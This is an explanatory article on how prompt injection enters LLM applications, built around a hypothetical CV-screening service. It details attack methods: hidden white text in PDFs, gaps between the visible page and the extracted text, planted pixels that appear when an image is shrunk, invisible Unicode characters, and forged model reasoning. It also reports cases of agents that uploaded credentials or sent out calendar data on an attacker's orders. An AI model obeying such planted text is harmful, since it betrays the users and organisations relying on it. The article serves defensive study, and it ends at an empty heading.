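# How multi-stage pipelines, prompt templates and user-editable inputs expose language-model applications to attack

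## The three stages of an application built on a language model

A large language model (LLM) is a neural network that continues text. It receives a sequence of tokens, which are often pieces of words, and produces further tokens one at a time. On its own it cannot open a file, look up a record or send an email. Other software does those things, and together they form an LLM application, which prepares input for the model, queries it and uses its answer. Email summarisers, support chatbots and coding assistants are examples. *LLM in the Middle* (Moia, Sanz and colleagues, 2025), a review of threats to such systems, lists the usual parts as a user interface, programming interfaces, databases, modules that process input and output, and the model itself.

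*JAILGUARD* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) describes an application built on a language model as a three-stage pipeline that processes the input, queries the model, and executes a downstream task, which can be anything the application does with the answer. The paper uses this description to place an attack detector just before the query, but it also helps in finding where attacks enter and where they take effect. During the first stage, the application may wrap the request in a template or add supplementary details, so the model receives more text than the user submitted. The paper adds that many systems let users write and edit the model input.

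*How Not to Detect Prompt Injections with an LLM* (2025) formalizes the same process by defining a task as a triple $(s_t, x_t, y_t)$: an instruction, some data, and the output the application should get. The application joins the instruction and the data and sends the result, $s_t \| x_t$, to the model. The model has done the task if its answer means the same as $y_t$. For example, if the instruction asks for a summary of all emails about bank statements from the last six months, $x_t$ is the emails, and the application may show the summary to the user or use it to start a tax filing. According to *PIShield* (2025), the instruction may come from the user, the application's provider or both, while the data come from emails, web pages or the replies of other programs.

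### A constructed example: screening job applicants

Zhang and colleagues mention hiring software that sends emails based on the model's answer. The hypothetical example here extends that case.

An applicant uploads a CV as a PDF. The service extracts the text, puts it into a template with the job description, and adds two passages retrieved from the employer's hiring policy. The recruiter can see and edit the assembled prompt before it goes to the model. The model returns a verdict in JSON, a text format made of named fields. The service then emails the applicant and updates the applicant database. Five parties are involved: the applicant, the recruiter, the HR staff who maintain the policy documents, the developer of the service, and the company that provides the model.

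*Defending Against Prompt Injection with DataFilter* (2025) uses a simpler version. A fixed prompt asks for a candidate's strengths and weaknesses, and the CV follows as data. The prompt is trusted because the system's designer wrote it, and the CV is not. An applicant who plants an instruction in the CV might get extra attention from HR. The longer version is needed here because a recruiter can make edits and other people maintain the policy store, so the application doesn't divide neatly into one trusted half and one untrusted half.

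### Following one application through the service

The request starts when the applicant's browser sends the PDF to the service, along with a file name and whatever the applicant typed into the form. The applicant controls all of it, including metadata and layout commands that nobody reading the page would see. The server can check the file's size and type, but a valid PDF can still contain hostile text.

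Next, a converter extracts the file's text and returns it as a string. The converter is usually a library that the developer chose but did not write. The applicant wrote the content, but the converter's rules determine which parts of the file are kept and in what order. The string may therefore differ from what the recruiter sees in the PDF. *Defending Against Prompt Injection with DataFilter* mentions white text on a white background, which is invisible on the page but appears in the string like any other text.

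The next stage is the application template, which is fixed text written by the developer, with slots where the program inserts values at run time. In the hiring service, the fixed text contains instructions to compare the candidate with the job and return a JSON answer with specified fields. One slot is for the recruiter's job description and another is for the candidate's CV. Once the program has filled both, a single string contains text from the developer, the recruiter and the candidate.

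The service now adds supplementary context, meaning text that an application adds to the request, such as retrieved documents, tool results or stored memory. It searches the policy store and appends the two passages that match best. HR staff wrote these passages, but anyone with editing rights to the store could have written them. The applicant can't edit the store, but has some influence over which passages the service picks if the search query includes words from the CV. In its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) lists this kind of run-time assembly among the common practices that expose applications to attack. An attacker can tamper with a source that the application will later read, without interacting with the application itself.

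At this point the recruiter's browser shows the assembled prompt in a text box. The whole prompt is now user-editable input, which is any part of the model's input that the client, the program on the user's side, can set or change. In other applications, this may be the earlier messages of a conversation or a prefill, which is text at the start of the model's answer that the model then continues. If the server accepts the returned text unchanged, the recruiter or anyone who has taken over the recruiter's session can rewrite the developer's instructions, the policy passages and the CV.

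Zhang and colleagues cite only one work for their claim that "many" systems allow this sort of editing. *Low-code LLM* (Cai, Mao and colleagues, 2023) presents a research prototype in which one model drafts a workflow and the user edits it on a flowchart through six kinds of operation, such as adding or moving a step. The program turns the edited chart back into text and gives it to a second model with instructions to follow it strictly. Cai and colleagues qualitatively judged four pilot cases, all on GPT-3.5-turbo, which show that the design can work but not that it is widespread. In these cases, "user" can also mean two different people. In the hotel assistant, the manager edits the workflow and guests talk to the resulting assistant. In the résumé helper, an HR expert edits the workflow and job seekers talk to the assistant. The person editing the workflow and the person in the conversation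 may want different things.

After the edit, the service must package the prompt as messages, the input format for chat models. Each message has a role (system, user, assistant or tool) that indicates whose text it is and how much authority it should have. The hiring service sends a short system message in which the developer describes the assistant's job, followed by a user message containing the entire edited prompt. A model-specific chat template then converts these messages into one token sequence with role markers. Many chat templates build the markers from reserved tokens, which are single tokens that mark structure, such as the start of a turn, and should never occur in ordinary text.

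The application template, which holds the developer's wording for one task, is easy to confuse with the chat template, which the model's provider designed and which stays the same for every task. The developer still assigns the roles in the chat template, so a role label does not establish who wrote the text under it. In this service, the CV is labelled "user" although the applicant uses only the upload form.

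*Know Thy Enemy* (2026) finds a similar mixture using a different method. It borrows from dataflow analysis, a technique for tracing how values move through a program, to follow outside content through several application frameworks to its final position in the model's input. Every route ends in one of four regions: user content, external data, a combination of the two, or an otherwise empty context containing only the injected text. The hiring prompt falls in the region that combines user content and external data.

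A tokenizer, often running on the provider's servers, splits the packaged text into tokens, which the model receives as numbers. No new party adds text at this step, but all five parties have now contributed to the sequence, if the provider's role markers count. This completes the first stage of the pipeline. The second stage is a single call to the model, which extends the sequence until it has produced an answer.

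In the third stage, the service parses the text that the model returns. It checks that the text is valid JSON and reads out the fields, such as a verdict, a list of reasons and a paragraph for the applicant. Anyone who contributed to the input may have influenced what the model wrote. The parser can't detect this, because a verdict that the applicant dictated is just as valid as JSON as one that the model reached by comparing the CV with the job.

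In the last stage, the service acts on the model's output. A component that does this, such as a database, a shell, a browser or an email sender, is called a sink, and the hiring service has two. *From Prompt Injection to Web Exploitation* (2026) describes how untrusted language can turn into privileged actions in the backend once developers trust a model to choose tools and fill in their parameters. The hiring service gives its model less freedom. Its code always sends one email and updates one record, and the model supplies only the values. Those values are still enough to reject a strong candidate or advance a weak one. The email goes to the applicant, who also wrote the first input, so if the model copied a confidential policy passage into the email, the service would send it to an outsider.

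Many newer systems repeat the three stages in a loop. NIST describes an agent as prompting a model repeatedly, processing each output, for example by calling a function that the model selected, and putting the result into the next prompt. What a sink returns in one turn of the loop becomes supplementary context in the next.

### Attack surface and trust boundaries

NIST's computer-security glossary defines *attack surface* as the points on a system's boundary where an attacker can try to enter, cause an effect or extract data. For an LLM application, these are all the places where an attacker can put content into the system or make it produce an effect. The hiring service's attack surface therefore includes the upload form, the policy store and the recruiter's text box, where content enters, as well as the email sender and the database, through which the service produces effects.

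A trust boundary is a point where content from a less trusted party enters a more trusted part of the system. The upload is an obvious one. The step from the model's answer to the database is another, but it is easier to overlook because the developer may think of the model as part of the service. What the applicant puts in the input can still affect the model's output.

*A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (Hashemi Natanzi and Tang, 2026) describes eight stages, from data collection to maintenance, and also treats them as security boundaries. Four of these stages (data collection, pretraining, post-training alignment, and packaging) concern making and distributing the model. The three-stage pipeline covers only what happens to one request, so it can't be used to locate a poisoned training set. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang give the best argument for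 examining the whole application when tracing a request, which is that the same string can be harmless in a sandboxed chatbot and dangerous in an agent that can write to a database.

### Who attacks whom

Prompt injection is content that makes the model follow an attacker's instruction instead of the developer's or user's. It is direct if the person using the application enters it and indirect if it arrives in other material. According to NIST, the attacker in a direct injection is the primary user and needs only the ability to send queries. In an indirect injection, the attacker is a third party who controls a resource that the model will read, and the primary user is often the victim.

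If a recruiter edits the prompt so that the model ignores the employer's policy against penalising career gaps, the recruiter is attacking the employer through direct prompt injection. If an applicant's CV contains an instruction to the model to return a favourable verdict, the applicant is attacking both the recruiter and the employer. This injection is indirect, even though the applicant uploaded the file personally, because the recruiter is the one using the screening service. The same CV would be a direct injection in a service where applicants chat with the model themselves, because the category depends on who is using the application and can't be determined from the text alone.

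A jailbreak is input meant to make a model produce content that its safety training forbids. A recruiter who used the text box to get instructions for building a weapon would be attempting one. A jailbreak attacks the restrictions that the model's provider built in, and the people it puts at risk may have no connection with the hiring service. The applicant's planted instruction is not a jailbreak, because no safety rule forbids a model to recommend a candidate.

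Zhang and colleagues distinguish jailbreaks from prompt injection, which they call hijacking, by the attacker's target. They define an attack as a search for a prompt $P_a$ such that the response $R = M(P_a)$ achieves a target $T$, where $M$ is the model together with its application. In a jailbreak, $T$ is content that violates the provider's usage policy. In hijacking, $T$ can be almost anything and may not violate any policy. A filter for harmful content therefore has nothing to detect in a CV containing a request for a good grade. The formula is a simplification because it treats the whole prompt as the attacker's, while the applicant in the hiring service controls only one slot of it.

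Moia and colleagues observe that authors often use "jailbreak" and "prompt injection" interchangeably. In *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a blog note of January 2024, the software developer Simon Willison objected that an earlier edition of NIST's taxonomy had wrongly classed jailbreaking as prompt injection. The 2025 edition has a wider category, the direct prompting attack, for every attack by the primary user. It includes both jailbreaks and direct prompt injection, a term NIST now reserves for cases where the user's instructions come after more trusted ones, such as the developer's. This partly answers his objection, but the same edition still discusses defences against jailbreaks under the name of direct prompt injection.

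Hashemi Natanzi and Tang allow that jailbreaking can be either a subclass of prompt injection or a goal of it. Treating it as a goal is more useful, because the two can occur together. For example, a CV might carry an instruction that gets the model to write abusive content, which its safety training forbids, into the applicant's email. The attacker would be using indirect prompt injection to achieve a jailbreak, and a developer would have to deal with both.

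## Why instructions and data in one text create an attack surface

The hiring service is vulnerable to the applicant's planted instruction because of how it is built, and any application built the same way has the same vulnerability. The argument for this has three premises.

1. The application joins text from parties with different authority into one sequence of tokens.
2. Nothing in the model enforces that difference in authority.
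3. The model's output has effects outside the model.

Therefore anyone who can write to any part of the input may be able to influence those effects.

This argument shows that a model can follow a planted instruction, but not how often it will. Even if the instruction failed a hundred times in a row, nothing would guarantee that it would fail on the next attempt. The argument applies only when some of the input comes from a less trusted party, which isn't the case when someone pastes their own notes into a chatbot and reads the summary.

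An application can rarely avoid joining the texts. The hiring service has to give the model both the CV and an instruction on what to assess. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang point out that the effects of an attack vary with the system around the model. MITRE, a US non-profit, maintains the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a public catalogue of types of flaw in software and hardware. The examples in its entry for prompt injection, *CWE-1427*, range from a racial slur in the output to an attacker running programs through a code interpreter.

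Role labels, the wording of a template and the model's training can all change how likely a model is to follow a planted instruction. Enforcement would require a rule that text from an applicant never acts as an instruction, whatever the applicant writes, just as an operating system can deny a program access to a file regardless of what the program contains.

### Target task and injected task

Liu, Jia and colleagues (2024), in *Formalizing and Benchmarking Prompt Injection Attacks and Defenses*, give a formal definition of the attack. It uses the same triple of instruction, data and desired output as before. The application has a target task $(s_t, x_t, y_t)$, which is what its developer wants done. The attacker has an injected task $(s_e, x_e, y_e)$. The attacker can't change the instruction $s_t$, but can replace the data $x_t$ with a compromised version

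$$\tilde{x} = A(x_t, s_e, x_e),$$

where $A$ is the method of attack. The application then sends $s_t \| \tilde{x}$ to the model as usual. The attack succeeds if the application accomplishes the injected task instead of the target task, so that the answer matches $y_e$. In the simplest method, $A$ appends the injected task to the original data. Stronger methods add text between the two that makes the target task look finished or cancelled.

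In the hiring service, $s_t$ is the instruction to compare the candidate with the job, $x_t$ is the original CV, and $y_t$ might be a rejection. The injected instruction $s_e$ is to give a favourable verdict. It needs no data of its own, so $x_e$ is empty. The developer's instruction reaches the model unaltered and may have no flaws.

The definition also separates injection from lying. An applicant who invents ten years of experience may get a verdict they don't deserve, but the service has still done its target task using false data. Detecting the lie requires checking references.

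Two cases fit the definition badly. A recruiter who rewrites the instruction in the text box changes $s_t$, which the definition holds fixed, although NIST would call this a direct injection. An agent that summarises a web page as asked but also uploads a private file has accomplished both tasks, so the definition would cover it only if "instead of" were changed to "as well as".

### How models represent the source of a text

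Providers try to mark the difference in authority, mainly with roles. If a model reliably treated text under the tool label as information rather than as a command, the second premise would be false. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) tested whether role labels have this effect inside the model.

A language model represents each token as a long list of numbers, called a hidden state, which it recomputes at every layer. A linear probe is a simple classifier that researchers train to read one property from those numbers. Ye and colleagues wanted a probe for role, but ordinary conversations would have been poor training data because text under the user label almost always sounds like a user too. A probe could score well on such data by detecting questions and requests, without responding to the label.

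They therefore took 250 passages of general web text, each 1,024 tokens long, and copied each passage under five role labels: system, user, assistant, tool and reasoning (the working that some models write before their answer). The words were the same under every label, so only the label's effect on the hidden states could distinguish the copies. For a token with hidden state $h_t$, the trained probe gives a probability $P(r \mid h_t)$ for each role $r$. Ye and colleagues call $P(\text{user} \mid h_t)$ the token's Userness and $P(\text{tool} \mid h_t)$ its Toolness.

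The probes also worked on real dialogue, although they had not been trained on any. In a correctly labelled conversation about growing tomatoes, the open-weight model gpt-oss-20b represented its own reasoning as reasoning with an average probability of 85%. When the researchers removed all the labels, the average was still 83%. When they put the whole conversation under the user label, the model represented the reasoning passages as reasoning with a probability of 85% and as user text with a probability of 2%.

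Text that sounds like a user but arrives in a tool result is the case closest to an indirect injection. Ye and colleagues sampled 200 conversations, put them under the tool label, and measured the passages that real users had written.

| Model | Userness, user label | Userness, tool label | Toolness, tool label |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 99.7% | 87.6% | 9.3% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 88.2% | 85.2% | 10.1% |
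| Nemotron-3-Nano | 88.1% | 78.7% | 18.2% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 83.6% | 75.7% | 19.5% |

Changing the label to tool lowered Userness by only 3 to 12 percentage points. It would have fallen close to zero if the label alone determined which role the model perceives. Ye and colleagues conclude that the boundary between roles does not exist in the model's internal representation. That is slightly too strong, since the label does affect Userness, though far less than the style of the text does.

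An internal measurement matters for security only if it correlates with behaviour. To test this, the researchers gave gpt-oss-20b access to a command shell and asked it to summarise a web page that contained a hidden command to upload a file of credentials. They kept the command's wording the same but varied the surrounding text across 212 framings. Some framings stated that the text came from the user, some presented it as tool output, and some gave no source. Over 1,000 attempts, the attack succeeded 2% of the time when the command's Userness was in the lowest band and 70% of the time when it was in the highest.

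Ye and colleagues used a regression to test whether framings that claim to come from the user are better attacks for some reason other than Userness. Userness still predicted success when they held the claimed source constant. Their coefficient implies that a rise of ten percentage points in Userness multiplies the odds of success by about 1.8.

They also built an attack that puts fake reasoning, written in the style of the target model's own, into a user message or web page. Models often acted on this text as if they had produced it. Rewriting the same argument in ordinary prose cut the attack's success rate on harmful requests from 61% to 10%. Since the argument was no weaker, this is good evidence that models acted on the text because of its style.

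The evidence for the mechanism is less complete. A linear probe shows what information can be read from the hidden states, but doesn't prove that the model uses it. The probes cover four models of 20 to 120 billion parameters, and the 1,000 attempts used only one of them. The behaviour is still enough to support the argument about attack surface, because the tool label was present in all 1,000 attempts and did not stop the attacks that worked.

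Labels may also have little effect on how a model treats the developer's text. In gpt-oss-20b, text near the start of the sequence registered as system text whether or not it had the label. When Ye and colleagues placed a correctly labelled system message 100 tokens in, it scored about 5% on the system probe. They also tested 160 prompts in which the system message and the user gave conflicting instructions. The ratio of the system and user scores predicted which instruction the model would follow, with an AUC of 0.74 (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). Prompt length had an AUC of 0.59. A system message at the start of the hiring prompt may get more of its authority from its position than from its label.

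### Why the remedy for SQL injection does not carry over

Software developers have faced a similar problem with SQL, the language programs use to send commands to a database. Suppose a web form asks for a surname, and the program pastes the answer between quotation marks in a line of SQL. The database engine parses the whole line to work out which parts are commands and which are values. A visitor who types a quotation mark followed by more SQL ends the value early, and the engine treats the rest as a command. This attack, called SQL injection, can let a visitor extract or alter the whole database.

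Parameterised queries solve it. The program first sends the command with a placeholder for the surname. The engine parses the command, which fixes the operations it will perform. The program then sends the surname separately, as a value. Nothing in the surname can add an operation, because parsing has already finished. This protection doesn't depend on recognising attacks, so it also covers new ones.

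A database engine processes commands separately from values. David C, technical director for platforms research at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), argued in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* in December 2025 that language models have no equivalent separation. A model uses all of its input to predict the next token.

The developer sends the instruction and the CV in separate fields, much as in a parameterised query, but the chat template merges them into one sequence before the model processes them. Any separation then depends on the model's learned behaviour. A database can also store a surname without interpreting it, whereas the hiring service needs the model to interpret the CV, because a line about leading a team of six should affect the verdict. The developer therefore can't stop the CV's meaning from influencing the model without making the service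 useless.

For this reason David C prefers to call the model an "inherently confusable deputy". A confused deputy is a program that an attacker manipulates into using privileges that the attacker lacks. The applicant can't write to the applicant database, but the hiring service can, and the applicant's text may determine what it writes. Developers can fix an ordinary confused deputy by checking on whose behalf a request is made. With a language model, David C argues, they can only reduce the likelihood and impact of an attack, and they should not use a model where the remaining risk is unacceptable. His argument rests on how current models work, so it may not apply to every future design. He says only that it is "very possible" that prompt injection will never be completely fixed.

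MITRE, by contrast, classifies the problem as a type of command injection. It defines the weakness as building prompts from outside data so that the model fails to distinguish user input from the developer's directions. Its first recommendation is to sanitise the input, the traditional defence against command injection, and it rates this as highly effective. David C warns against filters that block known bad phrases, because an attacker can reword an instruction in endless ways.

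In an example from MITRE, a program puts the identifiers of two catalogue entries into a prompt and asks a chatbot to explain the difference. An attacker types an identifier followed by an unrelated request, and the chatbot answers both the original question and the added request. The program encodes the answer before showing it on a web page, which protects the browser but not the prompt. MITRE's fix is to accept only identifiers made up of the letters "CWE", a hyphen and some digits.

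That repair is complete because the permitted format cannot contain an instruction. The hiring service could protect a field for a job reference number in the same way, but not the CV, where almost any sentence is legitimate. MITRE's high rating therefore applies to slots with a narrow format, and David C's warning applies to slots that take free text. MITRE also notes that the root weakness in indirect injection may instead be the use of a third-party source that the developer should not have trusted.

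MITRE's other example is less convincing. A user gets a joke-telling assistant to reveal a secret token in its system message. MITRE adds an instruction to refuse such requests and describes the risk as significantly mitigated. But in Ye and colleagues' web-page experiment with forged reasoning, the user's request included a warning about malicious commands, and the printed transcript still ends with the agent uploading the file. MITRE also suggests keeping secrets out of the prompt altogether, which is a much stronger defense because it doesn't depend on the model following an instruction.

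### How the chance grows with more inputs

Each writable input gives an attacker another opportunity. If an application has $n$ such inputs, and each has a probability $p$ of carrying an injection that works, the chance of at least one success is

$$1 - (1-p)^n.$$

Suppose the hiring service has five inputs: the CV, the form fields, the job description, the policy store and the text box. If an attack through each input has a 2% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is $1 - 0.98^5$, or 9.6%. The same formula applies to repeated attempts through a single input. At 2% per attempt, an attacker's chance of succeeding at least once exceeds 50% at the 35th attempt and reaches 87% after 100.

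The 2% is illustrative and combines the chance that someone plants an instruction with the chance that the model follows it. If only careful HR staff can edit an input, the first chance might be very low and the second high.

The formula assumes that the outcomes are independent, meaning that a failure in one place doesn't change the odds in the others. They rarely are, since all five inputs go to the same model. Suppose one wording in fifty always works and the other forty-nine never do. An attacker who picks one wording at random and sends it 100 times has only a 2% chance of succeeding overall, compared with the full 87% if they pick at random again for each attempt.

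For the five inputs, the chance of at least one success can be only slightly higher than the estimate that assumes independence. It ranges from 2%, if they all succeed or fail together, to 10%, if no two ever succeed together. For 100 attempts, the range is 2% to 100%, so the 87% estimate depends heavily on independence.

The 2% itself can also change. An attacker who sees the results can improve the next attempt, which raises the figure over time. Someone who controls two inputs can divide an instruction between them so that neither part looks suspicious alone. But David C points out that attackers will probably have to refine their attacks, so failed tool calls in the logs may reveal them early. If a service blocks an applicant after three suspicious uploads, that person cannot make 35 attempts.

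### Training, and models that resist simple injections

Developers can try to teach a model the difference between instructions and data by training it on tool results that contain commands and rewarding it for ignoring them. This clearly has some effect. Ye and colleagues planted plain injections in 100 web pages and counted an attack as successful if the agent tried to upload credentials. The models they tested did so in 0 to 2% of cases, apart from gpt-oss-20b at 26%.

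How broadly a model resists injected commands depends on why it resists them. If it ignores a command because it has identified the page as tool output, the protection should extend to commands of every kind. If it has instead learned that requests to upload credentials are usually attacks, an unfamiliar request could get through. Ye and colleagues argue that current models mostly rely on recognizing familiar attacks. If a model's hidden states represent a command in a web page largely as user text, and the model still refuses it, something other than the role label must cause the refusal.

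The forged-reasoning attack supports them. When the researchers added it to the same kind of command, success rose to between 56% and 70% on every model tested. Those models date from 2025, and Ye and colleagues expect further training to teach models to catch this particular forgery, so these rates are a poor estimate for later models. They do show that a model that almost always resists one form of attack can still fail often against another.

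Even if none of 100 attacks succeeds, the true success rate could be as high as 3% at the usual 95% confidence level. That is a high rate for a service that processes thousands of CVs.

A model that resists attacks by recognising them can also mistake legitimate requests for attacks. If it has learned to treat requests to upload files as suspicious, it will do so even when they come from the user, who has every right to make them. More legitimate requests are affected as the model learns to recognise more kinds of attack.

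Training could still teach models to separate roles. Ye and colleagues leave open how to build a model with clean internal boundaries between roles, but their probes can help check whether a model has them. If a new training method brought the Userness of tool text close to zero across many styles of writing, the case against role labels would be much weaker. However, the model would still have learned the separation from examples, without the guarantee that a parameterised query gives for every input.

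### The low number of recorded incidents

Prompt injection has caused fewer recorded incidents than one would expect from such a general weakness. It ranks first in the Top 10 for LLM Applications that the Open Worldwide Application Security Project, a non-profit, published in August 2026 (OWASP, 2026). But Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* reports, citing the document, that prompt injection would not be in the top ten by raw incident counts alone.

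Earlier editions relied on expert judgement. For this one, OWASP also tested the experts' ranking against real incidents. According to ReversingLabs, a security company, the project collected 7,714 records from public vulnerability databases and a database of harms from AI, and its classifiers found 6,639 with enough detail to sort.

OWASP explains the gap by saying that "teams fight injection hard", so fewer clean exploits reach a public database. This is plausible, but the counts can't confirm it, because they would also be low if attackers had little interest in prompt injection or if it seldom did serious harm. Many of the people who contribute to the list and sponsor the project work for companies that sell defences, which is a reason to want better evidence than their ranking.

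Injections are probably also undercounted because a successful one can be hard to notice. If an applicant's planted instruction produces a favourable verdict, the hiring service sends an ordinary email and updates an ordinary record, so nobody has anything to report. By contrast, false or misleading output needs no attacker and is often visible to the reader. OWASP found misinformation to be among the top risks by number of incidents, according to Infosecurity Magazine.

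Sorting vulnerabilities into categories may also hide some cases of prompt injection. One real vulnerability that MITRE lists under CWE-1427 was in a library that turned questions into database queries, where prompt injection let an attacker run arbitrary Python code. A classifier could reasonably file it under injection or code execution. OWASP's list has separate entries for sensitive information disclosure (second) and excessive agency (third), which covers damaging actions by a model with too many tools or permissions. Both can result from an injection.

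The low count of reported incidents weighs against any claim that prompt injection already causes more recorded harm than other failures of these applications. We can infer much less from it about the chance that an attack on a particular application will work. To estimate that chance, we would need to know how many applications process text from outsiders, how many of these applications attackers have targeted, and how many attempts succeeded, and the count includes none of these figures.

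## How converting the input can hide content from people and filters

When an applicant uploads a CV to the hiring service, the recruiter, the security filter (if there is one) and the model may each receive a different version. The recruiter sees a page on a screen, the filter might process extracted text, and the model receives tokens. An applicant can exploit these differences to pass an instruction to the model while hiding it from the recruiter and the filter.

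A human reader, a filter and the model may each receive a different version of an uploaded file. Content can reach the model without appearing to the reader only if the model's version differs from the reader's, and without passing through the filter only if the model's version differs from the filter's. Most differences are harmless, such as a logo that disappears during text extraction. A difference is dangerous when the model's version contains an instruction that is missing from the reader's or the filter's version.

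| Instruction planted in the CV | In $h(x)$ | In $f(x)$ | In $m(x)$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| White text; the filter reads the extracted text | No | Yes | Yes |
| White text; the filter reads a picture of the page | No | No | Yes |
| Visible text on page 12; the filter reads only ten pages | Yes | No | Yes |
| Visible text; the filter reads everything | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The attack in the last row can work without any difference, as long as the filter misjudges the text and the recruiter never reads it.

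Text extraction can also leave out content that is visible on the page. Liu and Ming (2026), in *What Users See Is Not What Models Read*, compare the claims on the visible page with those in the extracted text. The extracted text is sound if it adds no material claim to the visible page and contradicts none, and complete if it omits nothing that would change the result of the task. For example, if an employer requires applicants to disclose an expired nursing licence, an applicant could show the disclosure on the page but keep it out of the extracted text, making that text incomplete.

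### Document text that the reader cannot see

A PDF contains commands that place character codes at positions on a page, along with fonts that supply a shape for each code. A viewer draws the shapes, while a program that extracts text usually looks up the letter for each code in a separate table. The table lets people search and copy text set in unusual fonts, but the PDF standard doesn't require the extracted letters to match the drawn shapes.

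The simplest attack adds text that people can't see when they view the document. The text may be white on white, transparent, microscopic, outside the edge of the page or underneath a picture. In *PhantomLint*, Murray (2025) searched the web for phrases known from such attacks and collected 64 real PDF CVs with hidden prompts. Almost all of these prompts told the model to recommend the candidate or something similar. The search shows that some applicants do this, but not how many.

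Liu and Ming also describe methods that hide no text, so a filter that removes hidden text finds nothing to remove. An attacker can change the lookup table so that the page shows an R but the extractor returns an A, or use an accessibility feature to declare replacement text for a whole phrase. The file may also list a page's entire left column before the right one. If a CV has employers on the left and dates on the right, a program that follows the file's order separates each job from its dates. When a font has missing information, extractors must infer the letters, and different extractors produce different results.

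Common extraction software lets much of this through. In *The Hidden Threat in Plain Text*, Castagnaro, Salviati and colleagues (2025) tested five popular data loaders, the programs that read files into retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) systems such as the hiring service's search of its policy store. They used 19 techniques for hiding or disguising content in Word, HTML and PDF files, and the attacks succeeded in 74.4% of 357 scenarios. They also reported high success rates on six complete RAG systems, including NotebookLM and OpenAI Assistants. The 74.4% is an average over the techniques and loaders they chose, so it is a poor guide to the risk to any one service.

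PDF programs vary widely in how faithfully they extract the text on a page. Liu and Ming searched a machine-readable model of the PDF standard for ambiguities and built 532 groups of test files from them. In 72 groups, different programs extracted different text, and the researchers reduced these cases to 25 distinct ways the extracted text can differ from the page. They then tested 16 PDF programs for these differences. The open-source library PDFium had 22 and Adobe Acrobat had 9, partly because Acrobat failed to export some of the test files.

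They then sent documents to seven commercial model services, using models available in March 2026. They counted a gap as exposed if the model repeated the extracted version, and not the visible one, in at least one of ten calls. Each service exposed between 12 and 21 of the 25 gaps. The low threshold made little difference, since 161 of the 169 combinations of gap, service and task type that succeeded at all did so at least eight times. When the researchers removed the gap but kept the visible page and the question, none of 1,260 calls produced the planted answer.

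The software in front of the model mattered more than the model. Three Anthropic models of different capability (Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7) exposed the same 15 gaps, so a developer can't assume that a more capable model will close them. GPT-5.4 exposed 21 gaps through OpenAI's interface but 17 through Microsoft's Azure cloud. Running a model on one's own computer didn't help, since two popular desktop applications, Ollama and LM Studio, passed on the planted content for 16 and 17 gaps.

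Liu and Ming planted false claims in their documents and found that the claims reached the model, which usually treated them as part of the document. They did not test whether the model would follow instructions planted the same way. *When the Spec Sheet Lies* (2026), a study of software that drafts compliance documents, reports that injections embedded in a source document succeeded 57.0% of the time, compared with 73.2% for injections appended to the prompt.

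### Images that change when software shrinks them

Many applications shrink large images before passing them to a model. An attacker can make an image that looks ordinary at full size but shows text once it is shrunk.

Suppose the hiring service accepts scanned CVs. An A4 page scanned at 300 dots per inch measures 2,480 by 3,508 pixels, and the service reduces it by four in each direction, to 620 by 877. With nearest-neighbour reduction, the simplest method, the software divides the page into blocks of four by four pixels and keeps one pixel from each. If that pixel is at position $(a, b)$ within its block, the model receives

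$$m(i, j) = x(4i + a,\ 4j + b).$$

One pixel in sixteen determines the whole small image. The applicant can set those 543,740 pixels to show a planted sentence and leave the other 8.2 million unchanged. At full size, the recruiter would see the CV with a faint pattern of dots, which might be noticeable on a clean white background but could pass for noise on a dark or textured one. If the applicant gets $a$ or $b$ wrong, the software discards every altered pixel and the attack fails.

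Averaging the pixels in each block makes the attack harder, because changing one pixel from black to white raises the result by only a sixteenth of the full range. Many products use a method between the two, such as bicubic interpolation, which combines sixteen nearby pixels but gives some more weight than others.

Trail of Bits' *Weaponizing image scaling against production AI systems* (2025) demonstrated attacks that exploit the unequal weights pixels have when a picture is reduced. The security company's researchers first sent each product test patterns, such as checkerboards and concentric circles, to find out which scaling method and software library it used. They then chose pictures with large dark areas and brightened the pixels with the most weight. In the reduced picture, the background turned red and the hidden letters stayed black.

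In Google's command-line assistant, Gemini CLI, one uploaded picture led the model to send the user's calendar data to an attacker's email address. The attack also depended on a configuration that approved every tool call automatically. The method also worked on Gemini's web interface, Google Assistant on an Android phone and several other products. In Vertex AI Studio, the user saw the full-size picture, not the reduced one the model received. Trail of Bits published demonstrations without success rates, so it isn't clear how reliable the attacks were. The abstract of a later talk, Black Hat Europe's *Weaponizing Image Scaling Against Production AI Systems* (2025), lists audio transformations and dithering as other conversions that attackers could exploit.

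### Invisible characters and shortened text

Plain text can also hide content. Unicode, the standard that assigns a number to each character, includes invisible characters that take up no space, characters that change the direction of the text, and letters from different alphabets that look the same. Pajola's *PhantomText Toolkit*, the code for the data-loader study, can use all of these to disguise content in a file. A filter that searches for an exact phrase will miss it if one of the words contains an invisible character, but a model may still work out the meaning.

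Look-alike letters can also change what the model receives while the text looks the same to people. *A Survey of Attacks on Large Language Models* (Xu and Parhi, 2025) describes an attack on early language models in which such letters turned parts of a sentence into a symbol for unknown text. The attackers used this as a secret trigger for behaviour they had trained into the model.

A filter and a model with different tokenizers can split even an ordinary string differently, and Hashemi Natanzi and Tang note that changes to word boundaries can get text past a filter while preserving its meaning. (Text that imitates reserved tokens is a separate problem for the chat template.)

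Shortening the input can delete the developer's instructions instead of the user's text. Suppose the hiring service allows 8,000 tokens and puts a 300-token instruction before the CV, and an applicant submits a 7,900-token CV. If the program keeps only the last 8,000 tokens, it deletes the first 200 tokens of the instruction and none of the CV. Keeping the first 8,000 protects the instruction only if all of it comes before the CV. It is safer to shorten the CV before inserting it into the template.

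Cutting text can also hurt the attacker. RAG systems split documents into chunks, and *Confundo* (2026) points out that a chunk boundary can fall in the middle of planted text, which makes the system less likely to retrieve that text.

Summarising is less predictable than cutting. If the service asks a model to condense a long CV, that model also reads the planted instruction. It might copy the instruction into the summary, or follow it and write a flattering summary that leaves out the weak points. A filter that checked the original CV hasn't checked the summary, and a flattering summary may contain no instruction for a second filter to find.

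### Filtering what the model will receive

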